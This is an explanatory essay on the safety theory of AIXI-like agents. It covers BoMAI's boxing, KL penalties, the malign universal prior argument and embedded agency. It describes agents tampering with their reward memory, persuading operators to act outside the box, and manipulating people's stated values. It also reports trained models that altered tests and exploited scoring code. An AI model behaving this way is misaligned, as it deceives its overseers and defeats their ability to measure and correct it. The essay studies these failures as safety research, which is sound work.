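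BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose the actions in some episodes, rather than by acting at random. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of these episodes tends to zero and that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor. They expect it to do far better, but that is speculation.

Even here, the agent might believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to persuade the operator to start a process outside that would later alter the memory. Both models of reward fit the data perfectly if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

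Cohen and colleagues favour the harmless model by using a prior that penalises the memory a hypothesis needs during an episode. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens needs less memory than one that follows outside events as they happen. They prove, under an assumption about these memory requirements, that with a strong enough penalty the agent will probably end up seeing no benefit in affecting the outside world. They also test the assumption empirically.

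The proof covers the agent's eventual beliefs, so it gives no assurance about the early episodes. BoMAI is as impractical as AIXI because it has to consider a huge class of world models. Its horizon also rules out some uses, since it can propose a research plan within an episode but has no incentive to carry out the plan over several years.

### Goals about the world

Another remedy is to define utility over the world as the agent models it, rather than over its inputs. An agent that values the number of living trees gains nothing by holding a picture of a forest in front of its camera, because its model predicts no additional trees. Hibbard defends this approach in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He grants that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol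 for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

An accurate model isn't enough for an agent like AIXI, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that output percepts, and these programs need not label anything as a "tree". Cohen and colleagues treat BoMAI's world model as a black box for this reason. Someone would have to write a rule that finds the trees in every program the agent might believe. Designers could avoid this problem by supplying a finished model with labelled parts, but then the agent wouldn't need a universal prior. Cohen argues in an essay that nobody can write such a model by hand for the real world.

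The agent could also learn what people value from what they say and do, but this helps only if it cannot gain by changing their answer. Suppose people are equally likely to want A or B, and the agent can achieve A completely but B only to a degree of 0.4. Asking them honestly and then doing what they want has an expected utility of $0.5\times1 + 0.5\times0.4 = 0.7$. If the agent's utility depends on whatever they end up saying, talking them into A is worth 1. If its utility instead depends on fixed values, and the answer is only evidence of them, an answer obtained by pressure reveals nothing. Pursuing A is then worth 0.5, assuming A is worthless to people who want B, so the agent does better by asking honestly.

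*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a 2020 conference paper, calls a learning process of this second kind uninfluenceable and argues that an agent cannot manipulate it. The paper contrasts it with an algorithm that earns reward when a user enters the correct password, and so reveals the password while supposedly asking for it.

Someone still has to specify how people's answers relate to their values. If the agent learns this relation, it faces the same ambiguity as before, because an untampered record fits "people value what they describe" and "people value whatever appears in the log of their answers" equally well. Cohen concludes that the kind of information people provide about the goal is not the central issue, because the agent could control the physical implementation of any such information.

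### Pessimism

A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible hypotheses predicts. In the example with the paper, the camera model predicts a reward of 1 per cycle for covering the camera and the box model predicts 0, so the agent values that plan at 0. Useful work is worth 0.6 under both models, so the agent keeps working and has no reason to find out which model is right. This violates the premise that an advanced agent acts on the value of learning, and Cohen cites his own pessimistic agent as an example.

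Pessimism makes the exploration problem worse. Unlike the optimistic agents of Sunehag and Hutter, a pessimistic agent avoids an untested lever because it might lead to endless zeros. If the agent treats too many hypotheses as plausible, every action, including doing nothing, may lead to disaster under one of them. If it treats too few as plausible, it may exclude the box model and lose its reason to leave the camera alone. The agent therefore needs someone to turn to when it cannot find an acceptable action.

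### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can also let an agent pursue reward but penalise it for behaving differently from a trusted person. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of extra bits of log loss from predicting the agent's actions with the trusted person's policy instead of the agent's own. Developers of language models often use this penalty, with a model that imitates human text in place of the trusted person.

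The imitator is only an approximation of the person. Cohen and others argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the penalty can fail for this reason even if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian one. A Bayesian imitator is a mixture over hypotheses about what the person would do, and here dominance works against safety. If a hypothesis $\nu$ has weight $w$, an agent that behaves exactly as $\nu$ predicts pays a total penalty of at most

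$$\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

bits, however long it continues. Suppose the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation, in which the imitator gives a one-in-a-million weight to the idea that the person would now send a long series of strange commands. The agent can send ten million of them for a total penalty of about 20 bits. If the real person would send each command with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, a penalty based on that person would be at least about 10 bits per command, or 100 million bits in total.

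The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), had developed. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person gives it. Suppose there are three such hypotheses and two possible actions:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
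| Action X | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Action Y | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

The imitator never takes action X, since the person might never take it. The remaining probability of 0.5 goes to asking the person what to do. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A KL penalty based on the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one based on the person.

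*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* shows that, with high probability, the imitator's behaviour converges to the person's while it asks for help only a limited number of times. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in control also stay unlikely with the imitator. The guarantee requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chooses it, which fails if, for example, people trust a message less because a machine wrote it. It also depends on the person being careful. If the person had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the guarantee would not rule out a similar risk from the imitator.

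The main drawback is that there may be no policy close to the pessimistic imitator. In the table, half the probability belongs to neither action, so even an agent that always chose Y would incur a penalty of 1 bit per cycle. The agent may have to keep asking for help in unfamiliar situations, where people most want a machine that knows more than they do.

### Do trained systems value reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner objects that systems trained by reinforcement learning need not value reward. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, so a network trained to win at chess may value winning rather than the reward it receives for winning. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, but it does apply to arguments that extend conclusions about AIXI to trained systems.

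Cohen replies with the example of an agent that faces one new video game after another and gets 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out during the early attempts what produces reward, then act to produce it. He argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would consider it in other settings too and find that it works. He also rejects the comparison with people, who mostly don't pursue pleasure at any cost. People, he says, have innate drives that they didn't learn from rewards during their lifetime.

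A commenter on Cohen's essay points out a gap in this reply: an agent can predict reward without having it as a goal. A monk may understand that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation and still not want them. Cohen's video games show that a capable agent must be able to pursue the score when the score defines success, but not that it would choose the score over everything else when score and success diverge. If tampering was never possible during training, past training cannot reveal which goal an agent has, because an agent that wanted to win and one that wanted a high score would have earned the same rewards. If tampering was possible and increased reward, training would have strengthened the tendency to tamper.

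In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported trained models that altered tests, exploited scoring code or looked for ways to get a high score without doing the task. This behavior counts against the version of Turner's objection in which trained systems do the task and ignore how people score it. But it fits his account of training, because training strengthens the methods that raised the score. These models are not AIXI, and a model that cheats on a test need not plan to secure its reward permanently. A model that gave up both the task and an immediate high score to gain lasting control over how its scores are produced would be evidence of such a plan.

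## Could the prior favour hypotheses that manipulate the agent?

Some of the short programs in the universal prior may simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may have intelligent inhabitants. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could gain control over the predictions of anyone who used the prior. Xu (2020) set the argument out more fully in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It runs roughly as follows:

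1. A universe with simple laws has a short program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings with goals evolve and gradually take control of their surroundings.
3. To count as a hypothesis, the program also needs an output channel, which is a rule for reading bits out of the universe. It might sample one cell at regular intervals.
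4. The inhabitants may discover that their universe has a short program and that its output therefore has weight in the universal prior. They can then guess which output channels are simplest and control what appears there.
5. They work out where people in other universes use the prior for important decisions, and send the data those people are observing through the channels.
6. Their hypothesis keeps its weight because its predictions are accurate. At a decisive moment, they send something false that pushes the decision their way.

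The inhabitants influence the prediction only because an exact Solomonoff predictor takes account of everything their program does, not because anything passes between the universes. Unlike Pascal's mugger, they don't need to offer enormous stakes, because according to the argument their hypotheses have a large share of the probability.

### The accounting in bits

The intended hypothesis has to describe our universe and then specify where in it the data come from. Picking out one atom among the roughly $10^{80}$ in the visible universe takes about 266 bits. Specifying a camera's data probably takes more, because the program also needs a starting time and a rule that turns, say, the magnetisation of a moving hard drive into bits.

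The manipulators' hypothesis has to describe their universe and a simple output channel. If one civilisation in 1,000 would attempt the manipulation, that adds 10 bits. If they divide their effort equally among a million data streams, ours gets a millionth of the weight, which adds another 20. The comparison is therefore

$$L_2 + c_2 + d + \log_2 N \quad\text{against}\quad L_1 + c_1 .$$

Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the descriptions of our universe and the manipulators' universe, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the rules for reading out the data. The term $d$ accounts for the chance that the manipulators try and succeed, and $N$ is the number of streams they imitate.

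The manipulators save bits on $c_1$ because their hypothesis only has to pick from a list of important data streams, which they compile themselves, rather than describe at length where the camera is. They can also leave out users whose universal machine gives the manipulators' universe a long description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. On these guesses, ignoring all other universes and decisions would save 30 to 40 bits.

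Xu also estimates the length of the manipulators' program. In the programming language that makes it shortest, the Game of Life takes about 4 bytes, an 8-by-8 starting pattern takes 8 and a sampling rule takes 2. He puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. He compares this with at least a megabyte of information in the observations of someone using the prior to make an important decision. But a megabyte of observations doesn't require a megabyte program. If the laws of physics and a few hundred bits specifying a location generate most of the observations, the intended hypothesis is short too. Nor has anyone shown that intelligent life would evolve from an 8-by-8 pattern.

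The manipulators may also have to compete with an honest program, which could search simple universes for data streams that matter to users of the prior and output one, without relying on any inhabitants. Michael Cohen raised this possibility in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. In the discussion that followed, he guessed how many bits each part would take. The ranges show where he thought his guesses might move with more thought.

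| | Guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Beings with goals evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has produced no output before then | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a channel correctly and control it | 25 | 15–60 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later send something false | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Manipulators, total** | **81** | **44–187** |
| **Honest program** | **30** | **18–100** |

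On the central guesses, the honest program has $2^{51}$ times the weight of the manipulators' program. If we instead take the low end of every range for the manipulators and the high end for the honest program, the manipulators' program has $2^{56}$ times the weight of the honest one. Christiano expected the manipulators' program to have more weight, because he thought that for any rule that finds "an important prediction", there must be a simpler rule that finds something a civilisation has deliberately made conspicuous. Neither of them had a way to measure any of these quantities.

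### Is it a mistake to believe the manipulators?

Cole Wyeth used to think that if the universal prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, perhaps we should believe it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why he partly gave up this view. The universal prior doesn't take into account that someone is running a predictor, so under it the data could as easily come from the inside of a star. The intended hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. Hypotheses involving manipulators need far fewer of these bits, because manipulators only care about decision-makers. People using a predictor already know that they are using one, so the prior penalises the intended hypothesis for specifying something its users already know.

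Wyeth also quotes an argument by Wei Dai, who imagines another universe with the same laws as ours in which a civilisation builds a trillion physical copies of Earth. The program for each copy differs from the program for the real Earth only in its starting conditions and its location, so each should have roughly the same weight. But telling a trillion copies apart takes about 40 bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion unless the copies are in places that are unusually easy to describe.

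### Why the error bounds allow it

The error bounds for Solomonoff induction limit the total loss, but not when it occurs or how much it harms the user. Suppose the intended hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and predicts every observation with certainty, and the manipulators' hypothesis takes 990. The manipulators' hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the weight, and a billion correct predictions by both hypotheses leave that ratio unchanged. An important decision then depends on the next bit, and the manipulators send the wrong value. The mixture gives the right value a probability of about 1/1,025, which adds about 10 bits to its loss. The theorem allows a total loss of 1,000 bits, which is enough for about 100 deceptions of this size.

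Xu argues that the manipulators' program doesn't need extra length to store the moment at which the predictions turn false, because the inhabitants choose that moment themselves. Wyeth thinks this helps the manipulators only for a while. A prediction that they will intervene at a particular moment can have much weight only if that moment has a short description, and such moments become rarer over time. The predictor should eventually learn that nobody is intervening, but Wyeth accepts that the possibility could influence it for many years first.

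One commenter on Wyeth's post argued that the error bounds rule out manipulation. Another replied that manipulative hypotheses also predict very well on average and can time their errors, and offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bounds exclude them.

An agent such as AIXI is more vulnerable to manipulation than a predictor. If the manipulators promise a reward for some action and the reward doesn't arrive, their hypothesis loses its weight, though by then the agent may have done something irreversible. If they threaten to punish an action, the agent may never take it and so never test the threat. This is how the dogmatic prior controls AIXI, except that here nobody has to build the threat into the universal machine.

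### Could the manipulators succeed?

Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants cannot know their output channel. The output tape is write-only, so nothing they observe depends on what the program writes there. In his example, a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. This leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the inhabitants cannot reduce however intelligent they are.

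Christiano replied that most of these rules produce garbage, so the manipulators can ignore them and prepare many of the remaining channels at once. They only need a better chance of finding the right channel than an ordinary camera has. In the Game of Life, a camera's stored data would be an arbitrary-looking arrangement of cells, so the rule for reading it would be long. A civilisation that wanted a program to read its message could put the message somewhere much easier to describe. This is a good answer to the claim that manipulation is impossible, but it doesn't show that the manipulators outweigh the honest program.

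Another weak point is whether the inhabitants would have a motive to manipulate the agent. The universal prior ignores running time, but they would have to spend real resources on simulating other universes. Xu suggests that they would need roughly the same resources however many targets they had. Cohen adds that inhabitants who think someone is running their universe for its accurate predictions have a reason to keep them accurate, since a false one might end the simulation. He assigns 5 bits to the last step, which means that only one in 32 of the civilisations that imitate important data would then deceive anyone.

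Different civilisations might also push the agent in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Xu replies that one very simple universe may dominate for any given machine. If 100 universes had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1 percent, so that they rarely interfered with each other. This requires them to cooperate without communicating, which is a strong assumption.

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) doubts that the manipulators could understand their target, because they live in a computable universe while the person they want to influence uses an uncomputable prior. The argument therefore needs a gap between the power it takes to use the prior and the power it takes to understand it well enough to control it. One reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem can differ greatly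 in efficiency. That seems right for ordinary algorithms, but it supports the argument less here, because the prior's predictions depend partly on what other manipulators do, and they face the same problem.

Wyeth lists many requirements for the manipulation to work. The manipulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of computing power. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Our universe must be computable, and our predictor must be able to reason about theirs. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. His post is the most recent entry in *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, last edited in February 2026.

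### Predictors with limited computation

A speed prior would penalise the manipulators' program, which has to run through the evolution of life, a scientific civilisation and simulations of other universes before it predicts anything. With weights of $2^{-\ell}/t$, a program that needs $2^{300}$ steps loses 300 bits. But a program that simulates our universe from its beginning would also lose hundreds of bits. The prior would more likely favour some fast approximation, and whether that is safe depends on how it works. Xu mentions the researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that even fast programs may be malign. A fast program may search for another program to do the work, and it may save time overall by accepting a slower one that is easier to find.

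Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the part about Solomonoff induction is not essential, so the argument could matter in practice even though nobody can run Solomonoff induction. According to a review posted below Xu's essay, three conditions are sufficient: the system prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses directly concern its own observations, and it is clever enough to work out which civilisations might simulate it. Such a system could infer in general terms what the simulators want, as a person might, without having to run their universes.

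This version relies on the system being convinced by an argument instead of on exact computation. In the comments, the reviewer argued that such a system would find the simulation hypothesis astronomically more likely than the true one, because it explains so many more bits. A commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95 percent confident in any argument of that kind. The reviewer may be right about a system that consistently applies a fixed simplicity prior. This is much less clear for a neural network, which prefers simplicity only approximately and may never consider the question.

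### Changing the prior

Designers could try to remove the manipulators' advantage by giving more weight to hypotheses in which the data affect something important. The intended hypothesis would then no longer need extra bits to specify that the data matter. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* is pessimistic about this defence, because someone would have to define importance before the system had learned anything about the world. Aliens could also exploit a poor definition, for instance by giving their simulated Earths control over a region of space that meets the definition but isn't important.

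Xu discusses using very precise historical data to choose the universal machine at random. Manipulators who could not reproduce that history wouldn't know which machine to target, so they would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain from selecting favourable users. The defence fails if they can simulate the history with little computation or coordinate with one another.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

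The pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* offers a different kind of protection, which is to ask the person it imitates (the demonstrator) for help when its plausible hypotheses disagree. A manipulative hypothesis can trigger a request for help by assigning an action a low probability. But as long as the true hypothesis is also among the plausible ones, the manipulative hypothesis cannot make the imitator more likely than the demonstrator to choose an action on its own.

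The imitator ranks hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps as plausible each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which the designers have to estimate. The imitator's guarantees then hold with high probability.

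They illustrate the method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered 531,441 hypotheses about her choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or in about 4 percent of the cases where a client needed a recommendation, and no client left. The example shows that the number of requests can be manageable, but it doesn't test the defence against manipulation because none of the hypotheses was deceptive.

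Christiano described a much harder case in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that presents the result as a way to limit what deceptive hypotheses can achieve. Suppose there are $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and $N$ dangerous decisions. On one decision, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one false hypothesis predicts anything other than the right action. The imitator cannot tell these situations apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of requests therefore grows in proportion to $N$, the inverse of the true hypothesis's prior weight, rather than to $\log N$.

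Another participant sketched a more efficient rule for a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same situation and has two possible actions. Let $\delta$ be a lower bound on the weight of the true hypothesis and $\varepsilon$ an upper bound on the combined weight of the manipulative ones. The predictor discards every hypothesis with a weight below $\delta$ and acts if the remaining hypotheses all agree. It also acts if the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than $\varepsilon$, because the manipulative hypotheses cannot then have changed which action has more weight. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator.

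At first, each answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. Once that weight has fallen to about $\varepsilon$, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least $\delta$. The total number of requests is therefore roughly

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.0001, this comes to about 107. But Christiano thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, which would mean over $10^{30}$ requests. The number of requests depends on the same ratio of weights that he and Cohen could only guess at. He also pointed out that efficient learning methods probably run a single hypothesis most of the time, as when training produces one neural network. Such a system would have to find and run competing hypotheses to detect disagreement between them.

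## What goes wrong when the agent is part of its world?

AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives percepts from it, but is not part of it. A real AI system is part of its environment, because it runs on a computer that sits in a building, draws power and can break. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate AIXI's position with a character named Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game.

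Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change, and she has no fixed input and output channels. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself.

In "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, which they call dualistic. All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can describe a world that contains it. But Demski and Garrabrant also use AIXI as a standard for the theory they want, which would help us understand Emmy as well as AIXI helps us understand Alexei.

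### The anvil

Suppose an anvil hangs above the computer that runs an AIXI-like agent, and one of the agent's actions cuts the rope. Cutting it would end the agent's choices, but AIXI cannot represent that. Its hypotheses are programs that read actions and print percepts. A program may simulate the whole room, including the computer, but the actions still come from outside the program. Even if the simulated anvil flattens the simulated computer, the agent plans as though it will choose the next action.

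AIXI might still leave the rope alone. Some of its hypotheses predict no reward after the anvil falls, and experience with other crushed objects could favour those hypotheses. The problem is clearer when the damage affects only the part of the machine that selects actions.

Suppose the right lever gives a reward of 1 per cycle and the left lever gives 0.2. The agent can sell some copper from its own processor for a one-time reward of 5, after which the processor will only output "left". With 100 cycles remaining, AIXI values the sale at about 105, because it assumes that it will keep choosing the better lever. The sale is actually worth about 25, less than the 100 it would get by keeping the copper.

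AIXI would not learn from past malfunctions to expect more of them. Its hypotheses take its actions as given and gain no weight by predicting them, so it treats an action caused by a malfunction as just another choice it made.

### When an agent knows its own decision

An obvious remedy is to let the agent reason about itself as part of the world, but this creates a new problem. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note.

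If the agent is certain that it will take the five, it assigns zero probability to taking the ten. Calculating its expected winnings given that it takes the ten then requires dividing zero by zero.

Using logic instead of probability can be worse. Suppose the agent knows its own code and searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five brings more than the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0."

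1. Suppose a proof of S exists. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.

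The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five. More time to think doesn't help, because the argument holds for any search that is long enough.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to make AIXI part of its own world is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI. They note that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it fails.

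In joint AIXI, an action is evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under A, the agent pulls the right-hand lever with probability 0.9, and the lever gives a reward of 1. Under B, the agent pulls it with probability 0.1, and it gives no reward. Given that the agent pulls the right-hand lever, the weight of A is 0.9, so the lever's expected reward is 0.9 under joint AIXI. Under ordinary AIXI, it would be 0.5. Joint AIXI thus follows a form of evidential decision theory, in which one chooses the action with the highest expected reward given that one takes it. In causal decision theory, one considers only the action's effects.

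This prior gives every action some probability, so joint AIXI never divides by zero. But it can still choose the five-dollar note over the ten. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure that it will take the five, and four fifths of the remaining probability belongs to worlds where it malfunctions and gets nothing. It then expects only 2 dollars from taking the ten, so it takes the five, as it predicted.

Wyeth and Hutter's theorems concern the predictor inside joint AIXI. They consider a very simple world, where the agent's action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. They adapt a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never reliably learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture always assigns that sequence at least a fixed positive probability,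 so the joint predictor lacks AIXI's dominance property.

They also prove that rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to one fixes this case. The rescaled predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the agent does, so the original predictor doesn't keep expecting the wrong reward. At a bad step it might give the right reward 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001, with the other 0.299 missing because some programs stop. If missing probability means death, this agent keeps expecting to die in a harmless world. Whether rescaling also works for random environments is an open question.

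The bad action sequences are uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter had to allow them because joint AIXI's planning is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it cannot represent the process that produces its own actions. The proofs assume the worst case for those actions, but nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter have proved that the predictor can fail, but the claim that the agent behaves badly in reasonable worlds remains informal. The anvil problem also remains informal, and they prove nothing about it.

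### Two agents that cannot imagine each other

AIXI's learning guarantees require the true environment to be among its hypotheses. When one AIXI faces another, the environment contains an uncomputable agent, so it isn't one of those hypotheses. Each agent might still predict the other well, but the guarantees no longer apply.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that if players in a repeated game maximise expected utility and give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. This positive probability is called the "grain of truth". The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in that class the others are using.

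The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a small example of a class of strategies that is closed under best replies. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round $t$, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same form, so it is also in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the class is no longer closed if we add just tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

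Adding the missing strategy to the class does not repair it, because this changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best reply, which may also be missing from the class.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", and the program can itself consult the oracle.

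This seems to invite a paradox. A program could query the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold $p$ in the query. If it answers this query by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so both answers are allowed. The oracle also divides the probability that a program never answers between the outputs 0 and 1, so that their probabilities sum to 1.

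An agent with such an oracle can find the probability of any percept by repeated halving, and 20 questions narrow it down to within a millionth. To choose between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$, it considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this exceeds one half. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the answer is yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal.

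The whole agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and so is any computable world that contains several such agents. If the hypotheses are all programs of this kind, each agent's hypotheses include the other agents. Leike's thesis also gives this solution, for every prior over this class that a program can approximate from below.

The original existence proof did not show how to construct an oracle. Leike and colleagues found one that is limit-computable. Their procedure lists all the questions and, at stage $k$, answers the first $k$ of them to a precision of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs those questions are about for $k$ steps to check that the answers are consistent. When it gets stuck, it revises earlier answers. It backtracks to each stage only finitely often, so the answers eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter think people may underrate this approach, because a program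 can approximate the resulting agent more directly than it can approximate AIXI.

### What happens when they play

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the full proof that Bayesian players of this kind come to play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium in a repeated game where each player knows the payoffs and sees every move. Leike and colleagues had claimed this without constructing the required class of strategies.

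In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. The theorem implies that players who care almost only about the current round will approach this equilibrium, even though expected-utility maximisation never requires a player to randomise. The oracle supplies the randomness when the two actions have equal value.

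The theorem doesn't promise cooperation, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The dogmatic prior again causes problems if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give the example of two such Bayesian players in matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each believes that any change would probably bring zero reward forever. So neither ever learns, even though both have a grain of truth.

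Thompson samplers, which act on hypotheses drawn at random from their beliefs, do explore enough. Leike and colleagues prove that when these agents play any computable game, the probability that each player is within a given tolerance of its best reply tends to one, however small the tolerance. The players need not know the rules, or even that other players exist. Their strategies may still be poor in situations that never arise.

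These results seem to conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if payoffs are shifted by small random amounts, rational players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other, because exact ties between actions disappear and no player has a reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow shifts by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the actions' values tie exactly.

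The weak point is that all the players must share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify for real agents, though they suggest that members of a common culture might be a rough analogy. Reflective oracles let an agent's hypotheses include the agent itself, but they don't make the agent smaller than its world. It still has unlimited computing power and fixed input and output channels.

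### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead of searching through them, has a different kind of self-knowledge. Catt, Grau and colleagues (2023), who proposed the agent in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, have it choose

$$a_t \in \arg\max_a V_\xi^\zeta(h a),$$

where $\xi$ is its mixture over environments, $\zeta$ is its mixture over policies it might be following, and $h$ is the history.

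Their proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, and inherits its maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence, assumes that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers. They didn't construct a class for which this is true, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using reflective oracles. The proof also requires the agent to behave sensibly in situations it never reaches, and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown this for any choice of classes.

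A small example shows why that condition matters. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.4 now or open a door. Behind the door, it can press a button for a reward of 1 or walk away with nothing. It would press the button if it got there, but it currently gives this a probability of only 0.3. It therefore values opening the door at 0.3 and takes the 0.4. If it keeps facing the same choice, it may never observe what it does behind the door, and so never correct its prediction. AIXI, given the same knowledge of the world, would open the door because it would plan to press the button.

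*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes a theorem that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. Kim and Lee prove that a version that sometimes acts at random becomes nearly optimal without the condition on unvisited situations, though it still needs a grain of truth. In the example, random actions would sometimes take the agent through the door.

Self-AIXI can partly solve the copper problem. If minor damage has made its actions worse before, its self-model can learn the pattern and predict worse choices after the sale. But its prior treats the agent and the environment as independent, so it can't learn anything from its own choices about a copy of itself elsewhere.

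### Agents that recognise their own kind

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, removes this independence. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The prior then favours worlds in which other agents resemble this one. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits and an instruction to reuse it takes 20. Two copies of the agent then take 1,020 bits to describe, while two unrelated agents of the same size take about 2,000, so the world with copies starts with about $2^{980}$ times the weight.

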